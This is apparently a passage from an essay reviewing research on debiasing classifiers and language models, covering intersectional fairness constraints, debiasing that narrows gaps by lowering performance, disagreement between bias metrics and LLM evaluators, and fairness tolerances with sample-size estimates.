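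In *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021) measured how a hate speech classifier's true positive rate varied across groups. They used tweets labelled with the author's gender, age, location and race, which combine to define 80 groups. Before debiasing, a group's rate differed from the overall rate by 10.2 points on average and 33.8 points at most. They then trained classifiers with constraints on how far each group's rate could deviate, and allowed predictive performance to fall by up to 10%.

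Constraining each attribute separately reduced the average deviation to 3.1 points, but the worst-served group still deviated by 27.4. Constraining all 80 groups gave a higher average deviation of 4.7 points but a much smaller maximum of 15.0.

On a second task, distinguishing nurses from surgeons in biographies, separate constraints did better on both measures, so covering more combinations doesn't always help. Some of the largest deviations may also be unreliable because they come from groups with few examples.

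### Gaps that narrow because performance falls

A smaller gap may not benefit the group that debiasing was meant to help. Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023), in *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, tested four methods on biographies from 28 occupations. The table shows three, and the fourth, which uses separate classifiers for men and women, changed almost nothing.

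| Method | Gap | True positive rate, women | True positive rate, men |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 15.7 | 80.6% | 78.7% |
| Training for equal opportunity | 12.0 | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| INLP | 12.1 | 78.9% | 76.8% |
| CDA | 14.2 | 80.6% | 78.5% |

Training for equal opportunity narrowed the gap most, but it lowered performance by more than seven points for both women and men. INLP narrowed the gap nearly as much and lowered performance far less. CDA lowered performance almost not at all overall, but it narrowed the gap only slightly, and in 39% of occupations it widened it.

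Zhu and colleagues propose that debiasing should narrow the gap without making predictions worse for whichever group started worse off. None of the four methods met both conditions in more than half the occupations.

### When objectives and evaluators disagree

Free text is even harder to assess, because there are no correct answers to calculate error rates from. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, Islam (2026) studied climate change messages that language models had written for different audiences. One measure of bias was the gap in a "Persuasion Bias Index", which a program calculates from words that express agency, certainty and commands. Islam edited pairs of messages to narrow this gap. Two language models that were not involved in the editing then rated how differently the messages in each pair were framed, from 0 to 3.

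Replacing words by rule cut the average gap between messages for men and women from 0.727 to 0.309 on the index chosen as the objective. But both evaluators rated the edited pairs as more different than the originals, by 0.053 and 0.063 points. The same happened with messages for different age groups and with two other ways of editing. The evaluators rated some qualities that the index does not include, such as warmth.

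These changes are small, and the models used as evaluators are an unreliable standard. They gave identical ratings between 25% and 69% of the time, depending on the quality they rated, and one consistently gave higher scores. A person's judgments of 160 pairs correlated only weakly to modestly with the models' ratings.

The evaluators agreed more about the direction of change. In another experiment, a third model accepted only edits that it judged to reduce differences in framing. After these edits, both evaluators found smaller differences for gender and age, although chance could explain one of the eight results. Absolute bias ratings from a language model therefore mean little, but comparisons before and after debiasing can be informative if the evaluator stays the same and had no role in the debiasing. Raheem's word-by-word correction lacked this safeguard.

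### Parity within a tolerance

One reply to these problems is that perfect neutrality is unnecessary. A developer can choose the measure that matters for a given use, set the largest acceptable gap, and test whether the model stays within it. The constraints in Cheng et al. and Subramanian et al. already work this way.

The choice of measure is partly ethical. Chouldechova considers demographic parity suitable for hiring or university admissions, where the law may require it, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. Because the developer commits to only one measure, the incompatibility results do not rule out satisfying it.

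Impossibility results matter if a developer wants several fairness measures to hold at once. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even approximate versions of their three conditions require nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions. The size of the conflict depends on how far apart the base rates are. If precision and true positive rates are 0.8 in both groups, base rates of 50% and 48% give false positive rates of 20.0% and 18.5%, a difference that many users could accept. With base rates of 50% and 20%, the difference is 15 points.

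A tolerance is also useful only if the test can detect a violation. With 100 qualified people in each group and true positive rates of about 80%, the margin of error on the equal-opportunity gap is about 11 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 490 qualified people per group. Few data sets have that many for every combination of gender, race and age.

The reply is persuasive for a classifier with one well-defined task, provided that the developer sets the tolerance in advance, checks accuracy for each group, and tests again after any further fine-tuning. It is weaker for a general chat model, because the developer cannot know everything people will use it for, and so no single measure or tolerance can establish that it is neutral enough for every use.
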